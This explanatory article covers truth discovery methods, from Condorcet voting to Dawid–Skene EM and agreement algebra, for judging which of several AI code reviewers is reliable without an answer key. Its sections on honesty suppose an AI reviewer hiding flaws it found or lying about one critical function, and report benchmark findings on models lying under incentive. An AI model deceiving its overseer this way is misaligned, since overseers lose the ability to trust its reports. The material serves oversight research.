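# Using conflicting reports from several AI systems to estimate which one is truthful

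## The problem: several reports, no answer key

Truth discovery is the task of working out, from conflicting reports alone, which answers are true and how far to rely on each source. Computer scientists developed it for databases and websites that disagreed about simple facts, such as a person's date of birth. It now has a second use in deciding what to believe when AI systems give contradictory answers to questions that nobody on hand can check.

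Suppose an AI agent has written a large program for a firm. The overseer, who is responsible for the program, cannot read that much code, so she asks three other AI systems, A, B and C, the same yes-or-no question about each of 200 functions: can an outsider use this function to read customers' data? All three agree on 68 functions. On the other 132 they split two to one, with A in the minority 36 times and B and C 48 times each. On function 17, for example, A answers yes and B and C answer no. The overseer has no test that would show which answers are correct and no record of how accurate any of the three has been.

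Some tools already collect answers from several models. Mozilla.ai's tool *The Star Chamber* sends code to models from several providers for review and shows developers where the reviews agree and differ. The search company Perplexity has a feature that sends a general question to several models at once, according to CIOL's *Perplexity’s Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*.

Researchers in this field call A, B and C *sources*, a term that also covers people, websites and sensors. Each function is an *item*, a question whose true answer the overseer does not know. The *reliability* of a source is the probability that its report on an item is correct. A method is *label-free* if it uses no items with known true answers.

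An overseer can use a label-free method without an answer key, but someone still has to test the method on questions with known answers to learn how well it works. *UQ* (2025) tested language models on questions that nobody had solved, so no answer key existed. It used automatic checks that try to rule out false answers, not prove any answer correct, and it warns that the checks are often wrong. Measuring how often they are wrong required a different set of questions that came with answers.

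AI safety researchers call the overseer's wider problem *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares a 2016 definition, about making good use of scarce human attention, with a 2022 definition, about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The firm with the unread program faces both problems. Hiring more staff would help with the shortage of attention but might do little if the system outperforms the people checking it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Human verdicts on such tasks cannot replace an answer key, however many hours people spend on them.

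Comparing systems is appealing in this position because it takes few resources and requires no insight into how any of them works. When A and B contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, the overseer knows that one of them is wrong, even without understanding the code. Comparison also reduces the need to trust any single supervisor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, although nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are themselves aligned. It lists debate between capable systems among the common techniques. But formal protocols of that sort are still mostly confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory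 using one in production.

### Correct, accurate, honest

The word "truthful" can mean that a report is correct, that a source is accurate (most of its reports are correct), or that a source is honest (it reports what it believes). Owain Evans, in a call for research on truthful AI, shows how accuracy and honesty can differ. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but wrong. If it says the Earth is round to score better on a science quiz, it is being dishonest even though its answer is correct.

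An overseer who sees only the reports can estimate only how accurate each system is. Two systems might give the same 200 answers about the program, one out of ignorance and the other to hide flaws it has found. Their columns in the overseer's table would be identical, so any calculation on the table would give them the same score. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a system is lying.

A high score doesn't prove that a system is honest either. A system could answer 199 questions correctly, lie about the one function that matters, and still be 99.5% accurate. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a related worry about mathematical guarantees for AI training. A small error rate may be tolerable when the errors are random, but in the worst case an advanced system chooses where they occur.

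Telling a lying model from a mistaken one takes a different kind of evidence. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) collected it for 30 language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave each model a reason to say something false, then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral setting. If the model answered consistently there, they took that answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicted the facts as an inaccuracy. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although the more capable ones tended to hold correct beliefs over 70% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

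All of those models had come out by March 2025, many of them in 2024, so the percentages may well have changed since. The design is still instructive because it scores honesty without an answer key, by comparing the model's answer with the one it gives in a second conversation where it has no motive to lie. A model that gave the same false answer in both conversations would be counted as mistaken rather than dishonest.

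*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot see what a model takes to be true. The definition of honesty is also disputed. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) finds "says what it believes" too simple, since a system under pressure to be honest in that sense might find ways to change its own beliefs and then sincerely state a convenient falsehood. Reliability can be defined without reference to belief, which avoids this dispute, but it does not support any claim about motives.

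### Counting votes

The simplest label-free method is majority voting, which takes the answer that most sources gave for each item. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, defines it for repeated attempts by a single model, but the votes are counted the same way when the attempts come from different models. On function 17, the majority answer is "safe".

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three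 voters, about 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101.

We can see why by adding two voters to an existing group, where each voter is right with probability p. The new voters can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote and both vote against the majority. Among these narrow splits, the ratio of right to wrong majorities is p to 1 − p. The new voters correct a wrong majority with probability p² and overturn a right one with probability (1 − p)². The ratio of corrections to errors is therefore (1 − p)p² to p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p to 1 − p. Adding voters thus makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, and less likely if p is below it. For example, if 101 voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

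Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still fail to be independent, because they can read the same misleading evidence. For example, a comment in the firm's program might wrongly state that a function checks the user's password. All three systems would read the comment, and all might call the function safe. AI systems may be less independent than people because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they can share training data and even weights.

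If we consider functions with misleading comments separately from the rest, the errors within each group could be close to independent. But every source is probably wrong more often than right in the misleading group, so the theorem's first condition fails there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker theorem that still applies. If competence is high more often than it is low, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100%, at roughly the share of items on which the common evidence supports the right answer.

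### Weighting votes

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate, which AI systems seldom are. If system A is right 90% of the time and systems B and C are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right on only 79.2% of items. Adding B and C therefore gives a worse result than using A alone, even though both are better than chance.

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the best rule for voters of unequal ability. Each voter gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of being right, and the answer with the greater total weight wins. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states the same result and also traces it to a 1979 proof by Shapley.

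The rule comes from comparing how probable the reports are under each answer. The calculation assumes that "open" and "safe" are equally likely beforehand and that each source is equally reliable whichever is true. A's report of "open" on function 17 is then nine times as probable if the function is open as if it is safe (0.9 against 0.1). B's and C's reports of "safe" each favour that answer by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 against 0.4). Factors from independent reports multiply, so together B and C favour "safe" by a factor of 2.25. The combined odds that the function is open are 9 to 2.25, or four to one, so A is 80% likely to be right and the majority wrong. Taking logarithms turns the factors into weights that can be added, with 2.20 for A and 0.41 each for B and C.

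A therefore outvotes B and C whenever they disagree with it, and the weighted vote is right exactly as often as A is:

| Sources that are right | Probability | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.324 | right | right |
| A and one other | 0.432 | right | right |
| A only | 0.144 | wrong | right |
| B and C only | 0.036 | right | wrong |
| B only or C only | 0.048 | wrong | wrong |
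| None | 0.016 | wrong | wrong |
| **Total right** | | **79.2%** | **90%** |

Weak sources can still improve accuracy under this rule. Shapley and Grofman give an example with five voters whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best single voter is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters decide the outcome unless they disagree, in which case their weights cancel and the three weak voters break the tie.

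A source's weight depends only on its own accuracy. The weight is zero at p = 0.5 and negative below that, so a source that is wrong nine times in ten is as useful as A, provided the overseer knows to believe the opposite of what it reports.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves that the weighted vote's probability of error is small exactly when the sum of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)) over all sources is large. A contributes 0.88 to that sum and B contributes 0.04, so by this measure it takes about 22 sources like B to replace one like A.

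All of this assumes that the overseer knows each source's accuracy, which Berend and Sapir call a very restrictive assumption in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*. An overseer who mistook B for the 90% source and A for a 60% one would always follow B and be right 60% of the time, far less often than with a plain majority. Berend and Kontorovich analyse the remedy of estimating each source's accuracy as the share of past questions it got right. This requires knowing which past answers were right, and nobody knows that for the 200 functions.

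The overseer does have the table of reports, in which A disagrees with both other systems 36 times, and B and C do so 48 times each. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would produce these counts on average. Truth discovery methods are designed to infer the accuracies from the counts. One example is the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources' accuracies. When can the overseer use the pattern of agreement to find the weights that an answer key would have given?

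## Estimating the reliability of sources and the truth together

The overseer knows neither how reliable each system is, which she needs to weight their votes, nor the true answers, which she needs to measure reliability. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle behind the methods for this situation: sources that often give true information count as reliable, and information that reliable sources support counts as true. The principle is circular, but a calculation can start from a rough guess at one unknown, use it to estimate the other, and keep updating each from the other until the results stop changing.

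The survey gives an example with three sources and the birthplaces of six politicians. Two sources give Kenya for Barack Obama and one gives Hawaii, so a majority vote returns Kenya. At least two sources agree on four of the other politicians. The source that gives Hawaii matches the majority on all four, while one of the sources that give Kenya matches it on three and the other on only one. A method that takes these records into account can return Hawaii, even though only one source reported it.

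### Six questions by hand

Four sources, A to D, answer six yes-or-no questions. (They are not the systems that reviewed the firm's program.) A 1 means yes and a 0 means no.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Majority** | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie | 1 | tie |

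The first guess is the majority vote. It gives an answer for items 1, 2, 3 and 5, so we can score the sources on those four. A and B match the majority every time, C three times and D twice.

Raw shares would give A and B a reliability of 100%, and a source with that reliability has an infinite log-odds weight, log(p/(1 − p)). To avoid this, we add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each record. A source with h hits on n items then has a reliability of (h + 1)/(n + 2).

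| | Hits, round 1 | Reliability | Weight | Hits, round 2 | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 5/6 | 1.61 | 6 of 6 | 7/8 | 1.95 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 5/6 | 1.61 | 5 of 6 | 6/8 | 1.10 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 4/6 | 0.69 | 4 of 6 | 5/8 | 0.51 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 3/6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 3/8 | −0.51 |

The first-round weights break both ties in favor of yes. On item 4, A and B outweigh C and D by 3.22 to 0.69. On item 6, A and C outweigh B and D by 2.30 to 1.61.

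With all six items answered, we can score the sources again. D now matches only two of the six answers, so its weight is negative and its "no" on item 6 becomes evidence for "yes". The new weights don't change any of the answers, so the calculation stops.

The result is less reliable than it looks. The probability of "yes" on item 6 rises from two-thirds in the first round to 87% in the second, although no source has reported anything new. It rises because the second round treats the first round's guesses on the tied items as known answers. A would also have produced the same row by answering yes to everything without reading the questions, and we can't tell from the table whether it did, because every settled answer is yes.

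### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) gave this kind of calculation a statistical basis in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to use patient records to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response was unavailable.

Their model describes how the reports come about. Each item has a true answer that nobody observes, and a share p(j) of all items has the true answer j. When the true answer is j, source s reports answer k with probability e(s, j, k). These probabilities form a grid called the source's *confusion matrix*. A cautious code reviewer might have this one:

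| | Reports "open" | Reports "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Function is open | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Function is safe | 0.40 | 0.60 |

An "open" report from this reviewer favours that answer by a factor of only 2.4 (0.95 against 0.40). For a "safe" report, the factor is 12 (0.60 against 0.05), because the reviewer rarely misses an open function.

The model also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one source's error does not help predict another's. We can therefore multiply the factors from different sources.

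The EM algorithm then alternates between two steps. The E-step, short for expectation, takes the current error rates as given and computes T(i, j), the probability that the true answer to item i is j. If r(s, i) is the report of source s on item i, then

T(i, j) ∝ p(j) × ∏ₛ e(s, j, r(s, i))

The product is over all sources that answered the item. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the full fraction.

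The M-step, short for maximisation, takes those probabilities as given and re-estimates the error rates and the shares:

e(s, j, k) = (sum of T(i, j) over items where s reported k) ÷ (sum of T(i, j) over all items s answered)

p(j) = average of T(i, j) over all items

A function that is 80% likely to be open counts as 0.8 of an open function and 0.2 of a safe one. With an answer key, every T would be 0 or 1 and the M-step would just count errors. After each round of EM, the estimates fit the reports at least as well as they did before.

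A full confusion matrix needs a lot of data. With ten possible answers, it has 90 free entries per source. The *one-coin* version of the model uses a single reliability per source, as if the source tossed one biased coin to decide whether to be right. For yes-or-no questions with equally likely answers, its E-step takes the log-odds weighted vote and converts the result to a probability. Its M-step sets each source's reliability to the average probability that its answers are correct. This version doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If half of the functions are open, the cautious reviewer is right 77.5% of the time, and the model would give both of its possible reports the same factor of about 3.4.

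### Committing too early

The six-item calculation gave each source a single reliability, as the one-coin model does. It kept only one answer per item after each round, whereas EM's E-step keeps the probabilities. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) uses the one-answer, or "hard," version of EM because it converges in fewer rounds.

The 200 functions from the firm's program show the danger. System A is in the majority on 164 of them, and B and C are on 152 each. These records give A a weight of 1.52 and B and C a weight of 1.15 each, so B and C together still outvote A whenever the two agree against it. The hard version therefore stops immediately and returns the majority's answers, about 79% of which are right.

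Starting from the same records, EM with probabilities first lowers its reliability estimates for all three systems. By the sixth round, the estimates imply that A is more likely to be right than wrong when it disagrees with both other systems. After several hundred rounds, they come close to the example's true reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

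Expectation-maximisation (EM) is not guaranteed to find the best fit, even when only one exists. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) points out that the starting point matters a great deal because the function EM maximises is not concave. The function can have several peaks, and EM may climb a lower one. One remedy is to compute a better starting point with spectral methods, a family of matrix techniques, after which EM reaches the highest peak with high probability.

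For a long time, there was little theory to explain why the method worked well in practice. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gave a partial explanation by proving how fast the errors of a modified EM algorithm shrink. Other researchers extended the model, for example by giving each item its own difficulty. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) reviews several of these extensions and finds that no strategy is consistently best.

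### Other ways round the circle

Researchers working with web data often used simpler formulas. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu introduced in 2007, treats a source's trustworthiness t as its probability of being right. It calculates the confidence in an answer as 1 minus the product of (1 − t) over the sources that support it, then updates each source's trustworthiness to the average confidence in its answers.

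Pasternack and Roth (2010), in *Knowing What to Believe (when you already know something)*, call TruthFinder "pseudoprobabilistic", and function 17 shows why. It computes the confidence of each answer without counting the sources that oppose it, so the confidences can add up to more than 1 even when only one answer can be true. If A, with t = 0.9, supports "open", and B and C, with t = 0.6 each, support "safe", then "open" gets 0.90 and "safe" gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, for a total of 1.74. The one-coin model gives "open" 80% and "safe" 20%.

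The full version of TruthFinder also lets similar answers support one another. For example, a bookseller who lists two of a book's three authors adds some support to the complete list (Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014, *Truth Discovery Algorithms*).

Pasternack and Roth use scores for trust and belief instead of probabilities. They look for a fixed point, a set of scores that another round of updates would leave unchanged. Their simplest method, Sums, adapts an algorithm for ranking web pages. A source's trust is the sum of the beliefs in its claims, and the belief in a claim is the sum of the trust in its sources. After each round, the method divides all scores by the largest to keep them from growing without limit.

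Under Sums, a source that is right 10% of the time can earn a high score by making many claims. Averaging the belief in a source's claims instead would overrate a source with only a few claims. Pasternack and Roth's Average·Log is a compromise that multiplies the average by the logarithm of the number of claims.

In the Investment method, each source divides its trust evenly among its claims. The belief in a claim is the total trust invested in it raised to the power 1.2, so twice the investment produces about 2.3 times the belief. The sources then share that belief as their new trust, in proportion to what each invested. PooledInvestment uses a power of 1.4, but rescales the results so that the total belief in competing answers stays equal to the total invested in them.

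All these methods treat two different answers as a plain disagreement or need a separate measure of similarity. That suits birthplaces better than temperatures, where an answer can be slightly or wildly wrong. CRH, which Qi Li and colleagues published in 2014, handles both kinds of data together. It belongs to a family of methods that Li and colleagues' survey describes as minimising one total:

the sum, over all sources and items, of w(s) × d(report, truth)

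Here w(s) is the weight of source s and d is a distance. For categories, d can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numbers it can be the squared difference. The method alternates between choosing the truths that minimise the total and choosing the weights.

The weights need a constraint, since setting them all to zero would make the weighted total zero. One option is to require the values of e^(−w) to add up to 1. Each source's best weight is then minus the natural logarithm of its share of the total distance. A source that accounts for a tenth of the distance gets a weight of 2.30, and one that accounts for half gets 0.69.

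### Questions with several true answers

Most of these methods assume that each item has one true answer. Many questions, such as who wrote a book or which functions handle payments, have several. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) introduces the Latent Truth Model for such cases. The model treats every candidate answer as a separate claim that can be true or false.

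They illustrate the problem with the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint. Netflix lists only Radcliffe. A third site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who is not in the film. Grint and Depp each appear on one of the three sites, so a majority vote rejects both, and lowering the threshold to one third accepts both.

A single reliability score doesn't help much either. Netflix and BadSource.com are each right about two of the four names, if leaving out a name counts as denying it. But Netflix only omits true names, while BadSource.com also adds a false one. An overseer who knew this would trust a name given only by Netflix and doubt one given only by BadSource.com.

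The Latent Truth Model therefore gives each source two rates. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it lists a true answer, and its *false-positive rate* is the probability that it lists a false one. If IMDB has a high sensitivity, its omission of Depp from a film's cast is strong evidence that he was not in the film. The model counts an omission as a denial only when the source has listed someone else for the same film.

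Zhao and colleagues fit the model using Gibbs sampling, a method of repeated random draws. It starts by labelling every claim true or false at random. It then redraws each label in turn, using the sources' records on all the other claims to set the odds. A claim's estimated probability of being true is the share of later rounds in which it is labelled true. The model also assumes that false positives are rare. Zhao and colleagues warn that without this assumption, the model could swap all the true and false labels and still fit the data well.

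### How the methods did on web data

Pasternack and Roth tested their methods on claims that people had entered in Wikipedia. Checked against census figures, majority voting was right on 81.5% of contested US city populations, and their Investment method was right on 88.0%. For birth and death dates, voting reached 89.8% and the best method only 90.1%.

The gain was larger on artificial data, where each of 100 authors had an accuracy drawn at random between 0 and 100%. Voting was 73.5% accurate and Average·Log was 90.2% accurate. These conditions were favourable because the average author was right half the time and spread its errors over four false values, so each false value received only about an eighth of the claims.

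In a broader comparison, Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille rewrote 12 algorithms in a common framework and tested them on thousands of artificial data sets and five real ones. The table shows precision on the real data, meaning the share of accepted claims that were true. SimpleLCA is close to the one-coin model because it uses EM to estimate one reliability per source.

| Data | Majority vote | TruthFinder | SimpleLCA | Best method |
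|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 99.4% (3-Estimates) |
| Flight times and gates | 82.1% | 79.7% | 68.0% | 91.1% (Accu) |
| Weather | 63.1% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.4% (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 82.1% | 85.1% | 83.7% | 85.4% (AccuNoDep) |
| Biographies | 70.7% | 70.6% | no result | 70.9% (2-Estimates) |

The best method beat simple voting by only about three percentage points on average. A different method was best on each dataset, and identifying it required an answer key. An overseer who had no answer key and picked SimpleLCA for the flight data would have scored 14 points lower than with simple voting. Accu, which won on that data by nine points, is one of the few methods that look for copying between sources.

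The table leaves out an EM-based method called MLE, which scored 100% for precision, accuracy and recall on the book data. Its specificity, the share of false claims it rejected, was zero. These figures are consistent only if the test contained no false claims, in which case a method that accepted every claim would also have scored 100% on those three measures.

The Latent Truth Model's results depend heavily on the details of the test. Zhao and colleagues report 99.5% accuracy for one version of the model on claims about who wrote 100 books. In Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille's later test on book authors, the model found 98.4% of the true claims but had the lowest precision of any method, at 85.5%. Zhao and colleagues had cleaned their data substantially, and their dataset contained 48,153 claims, compared with 33,235 in the later test.

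Attia Waguih and Berti-Équille also found that the settings that gave the highest precision on the book data were not the best for other data. A method that can run without labels may therefore still need them to choose settings that work well.

On artificial data, nearly all the methods, as well as voting, came close to 100% precision when most sources were usually right. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and the items had few competing answers, most methods scored between 10% and 40%, which was worse than guessing. More competing answers helped, presumably because false reports were then split among more answers while true ones still agreed. False reports can't be split this way on yes-or-no questions, because any two sources that are wrong about the same function give the same wrong answer.

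None of the methods worked when the sources ranged from always wrong to always right along an exponential curve. Pasternack and Roth got good results with authors whose accuracy varied widely, but those authors were spread evenly across the range, whereas an exponential curve puts most sources near the bottom. This probably explains the different results.

### Testing the rules instead of the results

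Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, evaluate methods without data by stating axioms that a reasonable method should satisfy and proving which methods satisfy them. The most important axiom is *Coherence*, a precise form of the circular principle. If we can pair the claims of two sources so that the second source's claim is at least as believable in every pair and more believable in at least one, the second source must rank as more trustworthy. The same rule ranks claims by the trustworthiness of the sources that support them.

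Majority voting does not satisfy Coherence because it ranks all sources equally. Singleton and Booth consider methods that treat all sources and answers alike and in which an extra supporter always helps an answer. They prove that no such method can satisfy Coherence while judging each question solely by the reports on that question.

A small example shows why. Sources s and t disagree on one question, and nobody else answers it. On another question, two other sources agree with t and none agree with s. If each question is judged separately, the first is a tie and t's answer wins the second. Coherence then makes t more trustworthy than s, which makes t's answer to the first question more believable than s's and contradicts the tie. A method that learns from track records must therefore let the reports on one question affect how it judges another.

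Such influence should have limits, however. If two groups of sources have no questions in common, the reports in one group should not change the rankings in the other. Sums satisfies Coherence but breaks this rule, a failure that Singleton and Booth call serious and previously undiscussed.

Suppose the firm adds a second project in which six other systems give identical answers to 400 questions. Sums divides every score by the largest one, and the largest scores now belong to the new group. The scores of A, B and C and their answers at least halve every round, so they tend to zero and the method can no longer rank them. If the method skips the division, the scores grow without limit, but the rankings settle and the two groups no longer affect each other. Singleton and Booth call this version UnboundedSums.

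Sums also fails *Monotonicity*, the requirement that an extra supporter always makes an answer more believable. An overseer might not always want this. In the six-item example, D's support counted against an answer in the second round, which is right if D is wrong more often than not. Singleton and Booth accept that Monotonicity is unsuitable for knowledgeable sources that always claim falsehoods, and for sources that collude. Sums is the only established truth discovery algorithm they analyse, so their results do not show how the Dawid–Skene model would fare.

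They also concede that truth discovery, as they define it, may find only a consensus among the sources. Pasternack and Roth had run into this problem in an experiment on spelling. The sources were writers of news articles and other texts, most of whom used American spelling. Pasternack and Roth counted a writer's use of a spelling as a claim that it was correct, and took British spelling as the answer key. Majority voting picked the British form for only 13.5% of the words, and six of the seven truth discovery methods did worse. The full version of TruthFinder scored 7.9%. With American spelling as the key, the same output would have scored 92.1%.

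## When agreement reveals reliability

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the truth is what makes the sources agree, which was not the case in Pasternack and Roth's spelling experiment. When it is the case, three sources are enough to work out each one's accuracy with a few lines of algebra.

### Three sources and three equations

Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, half of the true answers are yes, and each source is right equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose also that errors are conditionally independent, as in the Dawid–Skene model. For a source with reliability p, let a = 2p − 1 be its *edge* over a coin toss. The edge is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

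Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂)/2

Let m₁₂ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. Then m₁₂ = a₁a₂, and the overseer can measure m₁₂ without knowing any true answers.

With two sources, the agreement rate gives one equation with two unknowns, the accuracy of each source. If they agree on 66% of the items, the product of their edges is 0.32. They could be right 90% and 70% of the time, or 78% each, or one could be perfect and the other right 66% of the time.

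A third source adds one unknown but two equations. We can now combine the three rates so that the other two edges cancel:

m₁₂ × m₁₃ ÷ m₂₃ = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃) ÷ (a₂a₃) = a₁²

Here is an example:

| Pair | Agreement rate | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

The formula gives a₁² = 0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8. Dividing the first two values of m by 0.8 gives a₂ = 0.4 and a₃ = 0.2. The three accuracies are therefore 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

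The same formula works for the firm's program. System A agrees with B on 116 of the 200 functions and with C on 116, while B and C agree on 104. The values of m are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which give accuracies of 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.6 for C. EM needed several hundred rounds to get close to those accuracies.

### The mirror solution

The equation a₁² = 0.64 has a second root, −0.8, which gives edges of −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2 and accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. These fit the three agreement rates exactly as well as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 do, because two sources that are usually wrong about a yes-or-no question also tend to agree.

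More reports would not show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. If we swap yes and no throughout the hidden answer key and replace every p by 1 − p, each possible table of reports has the same probability as before. The overseer therefore has to make an assumption that the reports can't confirm, usually that the sources are mostly better than chance.

The assumption that sources are mostly better than chance can be read in two ways. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most of the sources beat chance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, assume that the sources' average accuracy does. These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose A agrees with B on 42% of items and with C on 42%, while B and C agree on 52%. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4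 for A, B and C fit these rates, and so do 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. An overseer who assumes that most sources beat chance would choose the second solution and believe the opposite of whatever A reports. One who assumes that the average beats chance would choose the first, where the mean is 0.57 rather than 0.43, and trust A.

If the assumption is false, the method reverses the ranking. It would estimate accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 as 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, ranking the worst system first. This could happen if most functions in a program had misleading comments.

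### Why many possible answers help

With more than two options, false reports can split among several wrong answers, so agreement is better evidence that the sources are right.

Suppose two independent sources are each right 30% of the time, and all answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. With ten options, both sources are right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both are wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.49 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.054. An answer they agree on is therefore correct with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.054) ≈ 0.62. With two options, the sources always agree when both are wrong, so the probability falls to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16.

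| Possible answers | One source | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| 4 | 30% | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| 100 | 30% | 95% | 99.9% |

Agreement between sources strengthens an answer when the sources are more accurate than chance, which is 1/K with K options. A source that is right 30% of the time is worse than chance with two options but better than chance with four or more.

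The 62% depends on errors being spread evenly across the wrong answers. If one wrong answer is so tempting that every mistaken source picks it, ten options are no better than two, and the figure falls back to 16%.

### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have argued about this effect since 1946, when C. I. Lewis discussed unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis explained that a false witness could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several false witnesses are about as likely to tell the same one as someone is to draw the only white marble from a very large number every time (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

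Lewis thought that each witness still needed some initial credibility, but Laurence BonJour held in 1985 that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if no single report had any weight. Michael Huemer in 1997 and then, more generally, Erik Olsson in 2002 proved that Lewis was right if "independent" means conditionally independent. A worthless report is just as probable when the claim is false as when it is true, so it multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, and adding more such independent reports leaves the odds unchanged. In the example with ten options, two sources that guess at random are each right 10% of the time, and an answer they agree on is still only 10% likely to be correct.

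The proof leaves some room to dispute what "no credibility" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Roche reads BonJour as saying only that a single report leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5. But with ten options, a source that is right half the time is far better than chance, and two such sources that agree are right 90% of the time. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) finds another exception, for testimonies that also agree on incidental details. If two systems call function 17 open and both point to the same line of code, they have in effect agreed on one of many possible answers. An overseer who asks for the line as well as the verdict therefore learns more from their agreement, unless something in the code led both to the same wrong line.

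Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, explains when agreement counts as evidence. Each report has to raise the probability of the claim without making it certain, since agreement adds nothing to a source that is never wrong. The sources also have to be independent, which he treats as a matter of degree. If one witness slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts.

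In practice the overseer doesn't know how reliable the witnesses are. Several independent witnesses can then make an implausible story more credible than a plausible one, which Bovens and Hartmann (2003) discuss in *Testimony* as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. For example, suppose each of two witnesses has a 20% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses at random.

| Possible answers | Probability of the answer beforehand | After one report | After two matching reports | Probability that both witnesses knew |
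|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 69% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 58% | 29% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 87% | 81% |

After one report, the answer with 99 rivals is the least credible of the three, but after two matching reports it is the most credible, because two guessers would hardly ever both guess it. The agreement also raises the probability that both witnesses knew the answer from 4% to 81%. However, having more options does not always make an agreed answer more credible, since after two reports an answer from ten options is less credible than one from two.
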